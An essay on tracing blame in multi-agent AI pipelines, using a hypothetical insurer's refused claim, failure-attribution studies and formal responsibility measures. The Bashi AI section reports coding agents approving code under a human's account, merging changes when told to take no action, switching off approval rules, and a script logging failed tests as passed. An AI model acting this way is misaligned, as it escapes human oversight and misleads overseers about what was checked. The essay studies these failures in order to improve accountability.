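Suppose the customer complains and the insurer agrees that it should have paid. With good logs, the insurer can usually find out which models misread the claim. It is harder to tell which of several errors caused the refusal, and it may be impossible to tell whether a person accepted the result or a model did so in that person's name.

### What a record has to hold

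In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal attribution (finding out which agent caused an outcome) from principal attribution (finding out who authorised that agent to act). They give three reasons why causal attribution can fail: the record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions.

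For the refused claim, the insurer would need records that answer four questions.

| Question | What the insurer would have to keep |
|---|---|
| What did each layer see? | The exact file, policy version and instructions that each model received |
| What did it conclude? | Every verdict and explanation, including a flag that the two-flag rule overrode |
| What could it have stopped? | The flag rule, the sampling rate and each model's permissions on that day |
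| Who acted? | A separate identity for each model, and the name of the person who chose each setting |

A judge's inputs are easy to leave out of the records. If the insurer keeps only the verdicts, an investigator can't tell whether a judge misread an amendment to the policy or never received it. The insurer also needs to know which version of each model it used, because rerunning the claim through a newer version would test a different judge.

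Keeping such records need not slow the pipeline much. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking each action before it took effect, and logging it in a way that exposes later tampering, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. This protection matters because the insurer and the developers of its models could each gain from an altered log. The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) points out that ordinary debugging logs cannot prove who wrote an entry or whether entries are missing.

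Du and Chen propose that every agent sign its messages cryptographically and cite the messages it acted on. In their simulations, forged log entries led to an innocent party being blamed in all 450 tests when the log was unsigned, but had no effect when messages were signed. Deleting entries made the verdict less precise, but the method reported what was missing and did not treat the gap as a reason to clear anyone.

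### Finding the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced automated failure attribution, which uses an AI model to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failed task from its log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of AI agents. Three experts divided up the labelling, settled uncertain cases together and checked one another's labels. The decisive error is the earliest one that, if corrected and followed only by correct actions, would have turned the failure into a success.

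The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% in identifying the step, and some methods did worse than guessing. The experts also found the work hard and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. The labeling took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure.

Part of the problem was that the logs recorded what the agents had written but not what they had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21% of those failures could not be reliably traced from the outputs alone. They assembled 220 new failures with complete records. An AI investigator that saw only the outputs named the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. With the full record, it named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step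 raised its accuracy on steps to 33.3%.

Those figures are for an investigator who knew the correct answer to the task. When the investigator didn't know it, accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1% in identifying the agent and 26.1% in identifying the step. The insurer knows the correct answer once it has upheld a complaint, but not when it reviews decisions that nobody has questioned. In one of the three systems, the investigator also located only 8% of the errors in the first third of the log, compared with 52% of those in the last third.

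Accuracy has kept rising. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 50.0% in identifying the step, after filtering out irrelevant parts of the log. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the points where one agent handed work to another. Its tests included 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps, and in each main test it was two to three percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method, while processing far less text. Engineers can use a tool that misses the right step half the time to decide where to look first, but its output should not be grounds for firing anyone.

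The insurer's log is much shorter than these. Apart from the task agent's work on the file, it contains three judges' verdicts, the meta-evaluator's verdict and the random draw for human review. A person could read it in a few minutes. Even at 27 minutes each, staff could trace the month's 62 wrong decisions in about 28 hours, but they would first have to know which decisions were wrong, and that is the bigger problem for the insurer.

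### Several right answers

People can disagree about what caused a failure even when the log is complete. Suppose again that one judge flagged the refusal and two approved it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the task agent made the decisive error, because its error came first and correcting it would have led to payment.

Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a later agent that had the explicit job of catching the error and missed it. Here, that agent is the meta-evaluator. Read strictly, their formal definition gives yet another answer, because it places the failure at the moment when it becomes inevitable. That moment was the random draw that left the refusal out of human review, since a reviewer could still have stopped it until then. Nobody would hold a random draw responsible. Neither definition can identify the two-flag rule as the cause, because that rule is a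 setting, not a step in the log.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, finds no agreement on what failure attribution should identify. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several answers, naming different agents, can be valid for the same failure, and that a method should return all the plausible ones with its reasons. This approach suits a layered pipeline better than searching for one culprit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that with a poor attribution method, even a complete log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation".

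Du and Chen had teams of AI agents solve school mathematics problems. Each team had several solvers and an aggregator with a stated duty in combining their answers. In 95% to 98% of failures, a solver's error and the aggregator's failure to prevent the wrong result were both causes. In 58.7% of the logs that Zhang and colleagues had collected, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error, and the experts labelled a different agent as responsible.

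These results depend on what each agent was supposed to do. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. If the insurer never wrote down whether the meta-evaluator should reread the policy or only check the judges' reasoning, no one can tell from its log whether the meta-evaluator failed.

AI investigators may also blame someone when nobody was at fault. Du and Chen simulated accidents without a culprit and asked AI judges who was responsible. The judges named someone every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none". All of this evidence comes from simulations and test problems. Du and Chen have not yet tried their method on a working business system or a physical robot.

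### When the auditor reads other models' reports

When different companies run different steps of a process, an investigator may have only the reports that each company's agent filed. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested how well an AI auditor can locate a defect from such reports. Six agents handled successive steps in a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent reported what it had observed, whether it had noticed a problem, and which step it suspected the problem had started at. A separate auditor model read all six reports and had to name the step where the defect had entered.

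In 95% of runs, the auditor named a step that at least one agent had suggested. When all six agents were GPT-4.1 Mini, in 59.5% of runs none of them named the true origin. The auditor found it in 4.1% of those runs, while guessing among the five possible steps would have found it in 20%. When the same auditor read the original documents instead of the reports, it found the true origin in 60.3% of these runs.

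To find out why, Arslan deleted only the words in which each agent said where it thought the failure began, and left every observation in place. In these runs, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. But in runs where an agent had named the right step, the same deletion lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7%. The table also shows the results for a different model and for a simulated software project.

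| Setting and agents | Accuracy with suspicions, where none was right | Accuracy without them | Change in points where a suspicion was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.1% | 45.2% | −14.7 |
| Supply chain, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 35.4% | −9.0 |
| Software, GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.8% | 54.5% | −1.7 |
| Software, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 72.6% | +4.0 |

In the software project, deleting the suspicions did no measurable harm, since the changes where a suspicion was right were small enough to be due to chance. In the supply chain, deletion was a trade-off. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it helps overall if the agents miss the true origin more than about 26% of the time. At that rate, the gain from deleting wrong suspicions (0.26 × 41.2) roughly equals the loss from deleting right ones (0.74 × 14.7). The Claude Haiku 4.5 agents missed the origin in 27% of runs, close to their own break-even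 point of 25%, and deletion left the auditor's overall accuracy almost unchanged.

A more capable auditor reduced the problem but did not remove it. In runs where no GPT-4.1 Mini agent had named the true origin, GPT-5 found it 5.0% of the time with the suspicions and 28.1% without them. Claude Sonnet 5 found it 13.5% of the time with the suspicions and 52.5% without them.

Arslan also ran the supply chain without defects and told the auditor that there might or might not be a defect. The auditor mostly repeated the agents' conclusions. In 7,996 runs where every agent stayed silent, it correctly made no allegation. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party 34.4% of the time with the GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% of the time with the Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

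The wording of the question also affected the auditor's answers. In an earlier test, the instructions wrongly stated that there was a defect, and the auditor accepted this in 62.3% of silent clean runs with one set of agents and 83.3% with the other. An insurer that asks an auditor model "which judge caused this error?" is likewise telling it that a judge was at fault.

The insurer should therefore give the auditor the claim and the policy, but withhold the judges' verdicts at least until the auditor has recorded its own assessment. The verdicts would do little to help the auditor find errors in a blind spot the judges share, because no judge flags those decisions.

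Arslan had registered a different prediction before the study. He expected agents to be worse at flagging defects when told that they shared responsibility than when told that each was individually responsible, and he expected this gap to widen as more companies ran the six steps. The gap did not widen with either model. Telling agents that they were individually responsible did help them distinguish defective runs from clean ones, by 3.8 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 5.9 with Claude Haiku 4.5, but Arslan had not planned that comparison. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the benefit came almost entirely from the most emphatic of three wordings. These results add little support to the idea that AI agents leave problems to one another.

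The setting was synthetic, with invented paperwork and planted defects, and no agent's work altered what the next agent received. The deletion test was exploratory, but Arslan fixed the plans for the GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and software tests before collecting their data. The size of the effect in an insurer's pipeline is unknown, but the insurer can measure it on old claims whose errors it has already traced.

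### Who approved the changes at Bashi AI?

Reconstructing what the models did does not show who authorised it. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), Adam Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, describes how hard this was to establish at the company, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of its security controls, and chose to show that someone other than the author had approved every code change and that the required tests had passed first.

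Between 3 and 16 October 2026, 263 changes went into the company's main codebase, not counting automatic updates to outside software, and all of them met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account on GitHub, the platform where the company keeps its code. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji. Of the 71 changes, 57 carried signs that another agent had helped write them, yet in the record they looked like one person's work checked by another person.

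Manji could establish this only because transcripts of the agents' sessions had survived. From 28 September, when the team began working under the approval rule, Manji's account approved 86 of colleagues' changes, and an agent submitted every approval. Manji had made the decision in some cases and left it to an agent in others, with instructions to review critically, but kept no record of which were which. Nobody can now find out how many of the 71 changes a person decided on, so the count does not prove that human judgment was missing from all 71.

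The other 192 changes relied on approvals from two engineers, and Manji had no transcripts from their machines. One engineer said that AI agents draft the reviews, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post. A person was involved in those approvals but may not have read the whole change.

Agents at Bashi AI also acted without being asked and changed the controls meant to restrain them. One agent, told to do research and take no action, merged two changes. Others switched off the approval rule for individual merges, then restored it. On 14 October, an agent merged seven changes into working branches in 58 seconds, six of them before tests had started on the new versions. The approval rule did not cover those branches, and the combined change later passed review and testing. However, GitHub attributes all seven merges to Manji rather than to the agent.

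The company's own log was also sometimes wrong. On 1 October, a script recorded four changes as having passed their tests, but three had failed and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. These errors could be discovered because GitHub kept a separate record of the tests, which is a good reason to keep evidence that does not come from the tool under investigation.

Reid and colleagues list shared credentials as one cause of failed principal attribution, and they consider the technology to prevent such failures to be mature. Cryptographic signatures would not have solved the problem at Bashi AI, however. Du and Chen's guarantees assume that the signer of a message is also the one who acted, but an agent using Manji's credentials could have produced a valid signature in Manji's name.

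Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals made by people, and recording each decision through a channel that agents cannot use. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account. The study covers one start-up with three engineers. Manji directed the agents, managed the engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with AI assistance. These are limitations, but a technical lead has little incentive to exaggerate the number of approvals that nobody can account for.

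The insurer's human review could fail in the same way. If a busy reviewer let an AI assistant approve the sampled claims under the reviewer's login, the log would look the same as if the reviewer had read them all.

### Whose judgment was it?

If Manji had personally clicked "approve" on all 71 changes, the record would establish that a person had acted, but not that the person had understood the changes. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses the term "unowned judgment" for a decision shaped by AI that no person or institution is prepared to answer for.

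Ye's main example is the review of scientific papers. One reviewer might take a criticism written by a model, check it against the paper, agree with it and submit it. Another might submit the same words without being able to defend them. The logs of how the two reviews were produced could be identical, and a rule requiring reviewers to disclose AI use would not distinguish them either. In Ye's view, what matters is whether the reviewer can explain the criticism and stand behind it.

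The record of an approval can also omit part of what the reviewer decided. One of the Bashi AI engineers approved two changes on condition that someone fix a figure that could pass as valid when it was not. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. The same engineer reported usually reading a good part of a change but not every line. Manji suggests that teams state what an approval asserts. This engineer's approval would mean "I checked the agents' findings and accept the change", which is a weaker claim than an auditor might assume.

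Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", at which a named person must be able to explain a decision, endorse it, answer challenges to it and take responsibility for correcting it. An institution would require this for a few chosen decisions and would not have to log every exchange with a model. The proposal rests on argument and two illustrative cases. One weakness is that someone asked months later to explain a decision can come up with reasons they did not have at the time, or get a model to supply them.

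The insurer could reduce this problem by having reviewers write down which clause justifies each refusal before they see the models' explanations. This would take extra time on each of the 980 or so decisions in the monthly sample, but it would provide better evidence of the reviewer's judgment than a click.

It would not help with the refused claim, because no reviewer saw it. Nobody at the insurer judged that the policy excluded that customer's loss. People did decide to require two flags and to send out refusals unread, and the insurer can identify who made those decisions if it keeps a history of its settings. The results of a trial the manager ran before choosing the two-flag rule would be better evidence of whether she understood what it would let through than her signature on the form.

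## What makes one contributor responsible, and how large is the share?

With a good history of its settings, the insurer can find out who required two flags, who chose the models and who decided that refusals could be sent without anyone reading them. It must then decide whether any of these people deserves blame for the refused claim, and how much. Philosophers broadly agree on the conditions for blame, though they dispute the details. Computer scientists and economists have tried to calculate each contributor's share, but their answers depend heavily on how they define a share.

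### Four conditions for blame

On the usual account, a person deserves blame for an outcome if she helped cause it, knew the risk or was at fault for not knowing it, could reasonably have acted otherwise, and fell short of what others could fairly expect of her. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) states much the same conditions for people who act together. Their later article, *Voids or Fragmentation*, gives simple cases in which a condition fails. A sleepwalker is not responsible for the mess he makes, and a bank teller is not responsible for a robbery she could have stopped only by risking her life.

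Causation alone is far too broad a test of responsibility. Braham and van Hees mention a puzzle from the philosopher Helen Beebee, in which someone promises to water a neighbour's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, but nobody blames the Queen, because she had made no promise. Similarly, a claims reviewer could have found the mistaken refusal by searching outside her sample, but her omission is not a fault because she had no duty to search there.

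Philosophers disagree most about the knowledge that responsibility requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes two views: that people must be aware their conduct is wrong, or that they need only be capable of noticing what makes it wrong. A manager who never thought about wrong refusals escapes blame on the first view, at least for that omission, but not on the second, because anyone running a claims department is capable of thinking about them.

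### Thompson's defence of personal responsibility

Thompson, who named the problem of many hands, believes that these conditions apply to more people in an organisation than is usually assumed. One of his reasons is that, even if nobody deserves punishment, an organisation cannot redesign a role without knowing what the person in it decided and what else that person could have done. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately not assigning individual blame. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" instead, which gave reformers little idea whose job to change.

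He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. The insurer's refusal has many contributors, but if the outcome is described as "the refusal went out although a judge had flagged it", it can be traced directly to whoever set the two-flag rule.

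Thompson, following Feinberg, holds that which of several causes to emphasise depends partly on what people in each position were supposed to do. An oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected a duty, his failure may be among the most important causes.

Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit, because the harm may be out of proportion to all the blame that individuals deserve. If the insurer wrongly refuses thousands of claims over several years because one manager skipped a week of testing, her fault is real but much smaller than the harm.

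### Three excuses for the refused claim

Suppose all three judges approved the refusal, and a different employee had chosen each judge. Each employee can say that a flag from her judge would have changed nothing, since one flag does not stop a decision. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one of them, it works for all three, and then nobody is responsible for a vote that clearly helped the refusal through. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had there been no other sufficient act.

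Braham and van Hees use a related test, called NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Any two of the three approvals are sufficient to get a refusal past the judges, and each is necessary to its pair because one approval alone is not enough, so all three approvals are causes.

Most people are more sympathetic to this excuse than Thompson is. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2023) reports three experiments in which participants held a person more responsible when that person would have been harder to replace. But people do not excuse everyone whose contribution made no difference (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013, *Attributing Responsibility*).

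An employee might instead mean that any model on the market would have approved the refusal. This may be true if all the models share a blind spot, and then no choice of judge could have prevented the refusal. That is a good excuse for whoever chose the judge, but not for whoever decided that models alone could approve a refusal.

The excuse "I relied on the next check" resembles one that political advisers use when somebody else acts on their advice. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on Thompson's 1980 article, he accepted that the later decision can sometimes relieve an adviser of responsibility, depending on how much influence the adviser had. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a case in which one person drops a lit cigarette near a forest and, as the fire is dying, another deliberately pours oil on it. They held that only the second person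 caused the forest fire.

The insurer's meta-evaluator fits neither case well. The manager who set the two-flag rule was not advising an independent colleague, and nobody deliberately sabotaged her work. She relied on a tool whose reliability she could check. Under her rule, about 192 wrong decisions with one correct flag reach the meta-evaluator each month. If she knew that it misses 30% of errors, she knew that about 58 of these decisions would go out. Relying on the human sample would be even harder to defend, because 99% of decisions never enter it.

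Relying on the next check is reasonable if the person has evidence of what that check catches and if whoever runs it knows that others depend on it. The manager's position is worse if she also decided to show the judges' verdicts to the meta-evaluator, because that weakened the check she was relying on. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) found, in experiments on groups of people, that participants assigned more responsibility to those who could influence others, and more still to those who knew their potential impact.

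Thompson argues that an executive need not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake to be responsible for it, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. A manager at the insurer therefore can't be excused just because she could not have known that this customer's claim would go wrong. The insurer knew that its task agent got 2% of claims wrong, and it could have worked out the effect of a two-flag rule with simple arithmetic.

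Thompson adds that the standard of care should partly depend on how much the outcome matters to society. An insurer should therefore test more thoroughly before automating refusals of cancer treatment than before automating claims for spoiled food. Ignorance is a better excuse if a supplier secretly changed a judge the night before and no reasonable test could have detected the change in time.

The manager might add that she had no choice because her director had ordered her to clear the queue. Thompson compares officials who say this to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship but still chooses between those bad options. The manager remains partly responsible if she could have cleared the queue by paying small doubtful claims, or could have told the director what the two-flag rule would let through. The director is also responsible, because the order limited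 her options.

### How close was each contributor to changing the outcome?

The excuses turn on whether a person made enough of a difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a way to measure this. A contributor's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the contribution decisive. Someone who did not contribute at all has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six has degree 1.

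For the refused claim, the degrees depend on whether any judge raised a flag. In the table, the assumed alternative to the two-flag rule is acting on a single flag, and the assumed alternative to sampling is having people read every decision.

| Contributor | All three judges approved | One judge flagged | People whose choices to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task agent | 1 | 1 | Whoever chose and instructed it |
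| Each approving judge | 1/2 | 1 | Whoever chose and instructed the judges |
| Judge that flagged | – | 0 | Nobody |
| Two-flag rule | 1/2 | 1 | The manager who set it |
| Meta-evaluator | 1 | 1 | Whoever chose it and decided what it would see |
| 1% sampling rule | 1 | 1 | Whoever set the rate |
| Reviewer who never saw the claim | 0 | 0 | Nobody |

If all three judges approved the refusal, each could have stopped it only if another had flagged it too, so k is 1 and each judge has degree 1/2. If one judge flagged it, either of the other two could have stopped it by also flagging it, so those two each have degree 1. In general, if it takes m flags to stop a decision and f judges flag it, each approving judge has degree 1/(m − f).

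Under this formula, if all three judges approve a wrong refusal, each has degree 1 under a one-flag rule, 1/2 under a two-flag rule and 1/3 under a three-flag rule. The insurer can therefore reduce each judge's degree by requiring more flags to stop a refusal, which also lets more errors through. The people who set the rule should not benefit from that reduction.

The degrees in the table add up to 5 if all the judges approved and to 6 if one flagged the refusal. Their total is not fixed, so finding another responsible person does not reduce anybody's degree. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Each child has degree 1 if breaking the bottle takes both rocks, and degree 1/2 if one rock is enough and both hit at once.

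Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least roughly, how people allocate responsibility. But its accuracy depends on how the case is described. Suppose that the software gives each claim a random number from 0 to 100 and people read those numbered below 1. If the refused claim drew 37 and the manager could realistically have raised the sampling rate only to 2%, the higher rate would have helped only if the claim had also drawn a lower number, so the sampling rule's degree of responsibility would be 1/2.

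Each judge's degree of responsibility also depends on how the meta-evaluator responds to flags. If a single flag would have led it to stop the refusal, any one of the three judges could have changed the outcome alone, so each has degree 1 even though all three approved.

### From a model's degree to a person's

Later in the same paper, Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Their measure leaves out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter for moral responsibility. A judge model with degree 1 was critical to the refusal in the same sense that a faulty brake can be critical to a crash. To find out whether anyone deserves blame, the insurer has to look at the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided what it would see.

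It cannot simply give these people the model's number. Suppose one employee chose all three judges, all three approved the refusal, and another set she considered would have produced two flags. Each judge has degree 1/2, but her decision has degree 1, because changing it would have changed several votes at once. If no available set of judges would have flagged the refusal, her choice has degree 0, although each judge's degree is still 1/2.

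The insurer should therefore check, for each human decision, whether a realistic alternative would have stopped the letter. It can often find out by rerunning the claim with other models or settings. If a decision passes this test of causation, it is fair to blame the person who made it only if they also meet the other three conditions.

### Blame before and after the refusal

Chockler and Halpern offer a separate measure of blame, which depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the person's expected degree of responsibility across the situations she considers possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, each has a degree of blame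 of 1/10.

The manager's degree of blame depends greatly on the outcome in question. Suppose she knew the models' miss rates and believed their errors were independent. Any one wrong decision then had a 2.88% chance of going out with one flag, which would give her rule degree 1, and a 0.24% chance of going out with none, which would give it degree 1/2. Her degree of blame for a particular wrong refusal is therefore about 0.03.

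If the outcome is instead that at least 30 wrong decisions go out in a month, her degree of blame is close to 1. Although she could hardly have expected this particular refusal, she should have expected about 62 wrong decisions a month under her rule, compared with about five if the insurer acted on single flags. This supports Thompson's view that officials can be responsible for patterns of decisions as well as for single ones.

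Once we know that the refusal went out, but before anyone opens the log, the two-flag rule's expected degree of responsibility changes. It is 0.96 if the models err independently, because 12 of every 13 wrong decisions that go out carry one flag. If the models share the 10% blind spot, it is 0.53, because most of the wrong decisions that go out then carry no flag.

Even 0.53 may be too high, because it is calculated by treating "one judge had flagged the refusal" as a genuine possibility for decisions that no judge could have flagged. Chockler and Halpern discuss a stricter version that excludes unreasonable possibilities. Under that version, the two-flag rule's expected degree of responsibility falls to about 0.06, and investigators should turn to whoever relied on such similar models.

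The manager's actual beliefs may also be the wrong standard. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 if he is judged by what he believed, but high if he is judged by what he should have known, because the danger was well documented and he could have measured the patient's blood pressure. The mathematics cannot determine which standard to use. If the manager never asked what her rule would let through, the insurer should use the beliefs that a simple trial would have given her.

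A high degree of blame in this technical sense does not prove wrongdoing. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether he acted wrongly requires comparing his alternatives. The manager's alternative was to hold up more correct decisions. Judging whether that delay was worth accepting requires weighing customers' interests, which neither formula includes.

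### Shares that add up to one

People often want shares that add up to 100%, for instance to divide a fine. The degree of responsibility is badly suited to this. Chockler and Halpern admit that it is the same for the winning voter in a 1–0 election and each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although those in the larger election may reasonably feel less responsible. It also ignores the size of each contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999, and another dumps 100, each has degree 1/2 for the collapse. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights for such cases.

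*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) uses the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total among players in a game. To calculate it, one adds the players one at a time, in every possible order, and counts how often each player's addition changes the outcome. The Shapley value depends on all the groups that could have changed the outcome, while the Chockler–Halpern degree depends only on the smallest such group that includes the contributor.

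If all three judges approve the refusal, the Shapley values for the insurer's five models are 35% each for the task agent and the meta-evaluator, and 10% for each judge. The task agent and the meta-evaluator could each have prevented the refusal alone. If one judge flags the refusal, the task agent, the meta-evaluator and the two approving judges get 25% each.

These shares are of limited use because they depend on how many contributors are listed. In the one-flag case, adding the two-flag rule and the sampling rule to the list reduces every share from a quarter to a sixth, though nobody has done anything differently. An insurer could make each contributor look less responsible by listing more of them. Baier and colleagues' measure compares players within one description of a case, whereas Chockler and Halpern designed theirs to be comparable across descriptions. Chockler and Halpern's measure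 is therefore the safer starting point for deciding whether a person's conduct was blameworthy.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends these measures to agents whose actions have uncertain results. It also considers agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they may incur. Such an agent might act more carefully, but it might also learn to avoid casting the decisive vote.

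### Can it happen that nobody is responsible?

A responsibility void is an outcome that several people bring about but for which none of them is responsible. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that committees can produce one. Suppose three managers must decide whether to introduce the insurer's pipeline, and company rules require them to approve it if a majority finds it accurate, a majority finds it affordable and a majority finds it lawful.

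| | Accurate? | Affordable? | Lawful? | Should the insurer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The committee approves a pipeline that all three managers oppose. Pettit would say that none of them is responsible, since each answered every question honestly. Braham and van Hees disagree, because the first manager could have blocked the pipeline by also voting against affordability. In their view, a responsibility void arises here only if people accept a moral rule against voting strategically, and they doubt the rule is justified.

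Braham and van Hees also recognise voids that come from mistaken beliefs. If every manager had good reason to be certain that the models could not fail together, and all were wrong, none of them would be responsible for the shared failure. Braham and van Hees consider such cases too peculiar to worry about in committees. The conditions are hard to meet, because merely thinking a shared failure unlikely is not enough, and engineers have known since the 1980s that independently written programs can fail together.

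Braham and van Hees find their own reassurances less convincing outside committees. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible, because neither could have made a meeting more likely by picking the other place.

An insurer could fail in a similar way. Suppose one department chooses the judges and another chooses the meta-evaluator, each from the same two equally good developers, and by chance both choose the same one. Neither department could have made that less likely by choosing differently. But this is a responsibility void only if the departments had no chance to talk before choosing. If either could have contacted the other, someone had a reasonable way to reduce the risk, and a manager who oversaw both had a clearer duty to make them coordinate.

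The drawback of removing voids is that responsibility can become what Braham and van Hees call fragmented, with people responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee is split equally among Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. Alice's supporter is responsible for the job going to a social choice theorist, since a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but not for its going to a man. Charlie's supporter is responsible for the job going to a man, but not for its going to a social choice theorist. The chair is responsible for both features.

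Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure rules out both voids and fragmentation, one person must be able to force any outcome, whatever the others do. They reject such a dictator and prefer fragmentation to voids. Fragmentation makes it harder to say who is more responsible, and people who want to avoid blame can dispute each comparison.

For the refused claim, this drawback is worth accepting. The manager may be responsible for letting a flagged refusal through, another employee for leaving an amendment out of the file, and a third for sending refusals out unread. The insurer can correct all three failures without deciding who is most responsible.

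### The price of having only one person responsible

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, ask which decision procedures never leave two agents responsible for the same outcome. They use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean this overlap, not the psychological tendency to act less when others could act. They count an agent as responsible if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did.

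Their main example is how the United States makes laws. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. In the American colonies, the assembly, the king and usually a governor could each block a bill, so all of them were responsible for any bill that became law.

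The insurer's pipeline works like a colonial legislature. The task agent could have paid the claim, and the meta-evaluator could have stopped the refusal, so on this definition both are responsible when the refusal letter goes out. No single judge is responsible, even if another judge flagged the refusal, because the judges vote without seeing one another's verdicts and none can guarantee a second flag. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of the two approving judges a degree of responsibility of 1 when the other judge flags the refusal, because it takes the other votes as they were actually cast.

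Naumov and Tao prove that any procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, it must reach a point where one agent alone can choose any of the possible outcomes. If only two agents take part, one of them must be a dictator from the start. The theorem covers procedures in which agents act one after another and know what the others have done, so it does not cover a majority vote by secret ballot, which can avoid diffusion without a dictator.

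But a secret ballot can create the opposite problem. In a companion paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao show that when agents know what has happened so far, a procedure always leaves at least one agent responsible if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. They describe a dean who avoids an unpopular decision by giving it to a committee of three. No committee member can determine the result alone, so none is individually responsible. The dean is still responsible because he could have made the decision himself. A claims manager is in the same position if she could decide refusals herself but leaves them to three voting models.

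*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) notes that having agents act in turn can remove a responsibility gap but introduce diffusion. Suppose the insurer's judges voted in turn and could see earlier votes. If the first flagged the refusal and the other two approved it, either of those two could have stopped it.

To eliminate diffusion completely, the insurer would have to give up much of its pipeline. Suppose it let models pay simple claims and sent every proposed refusal to a claims handler with the final say. The handler would be responsible for each refusal, but so would the model, which could have paid the claim instead. To avoid this overlap, people would have to decide all 100,000 claims, about 100 times as many as reviewers now read. The models could only choose which handler received each claim, so they couldn't stop a handler's mistake.

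That gives up a lot for a doubtful benefit. Diffusion in Naumov and Tao's sense means that more than one party could have prevented the harm, which is the purpose of having several checks. Chockler and Halpern recommend low degrees of responsibility as a sign that a system can survive the failure of any one component. The insurer has more reason to worry about refusals for which no person is responsible. It can prevent these by giving a handler the final say on each refusal and accepting that others could have stopped it too.

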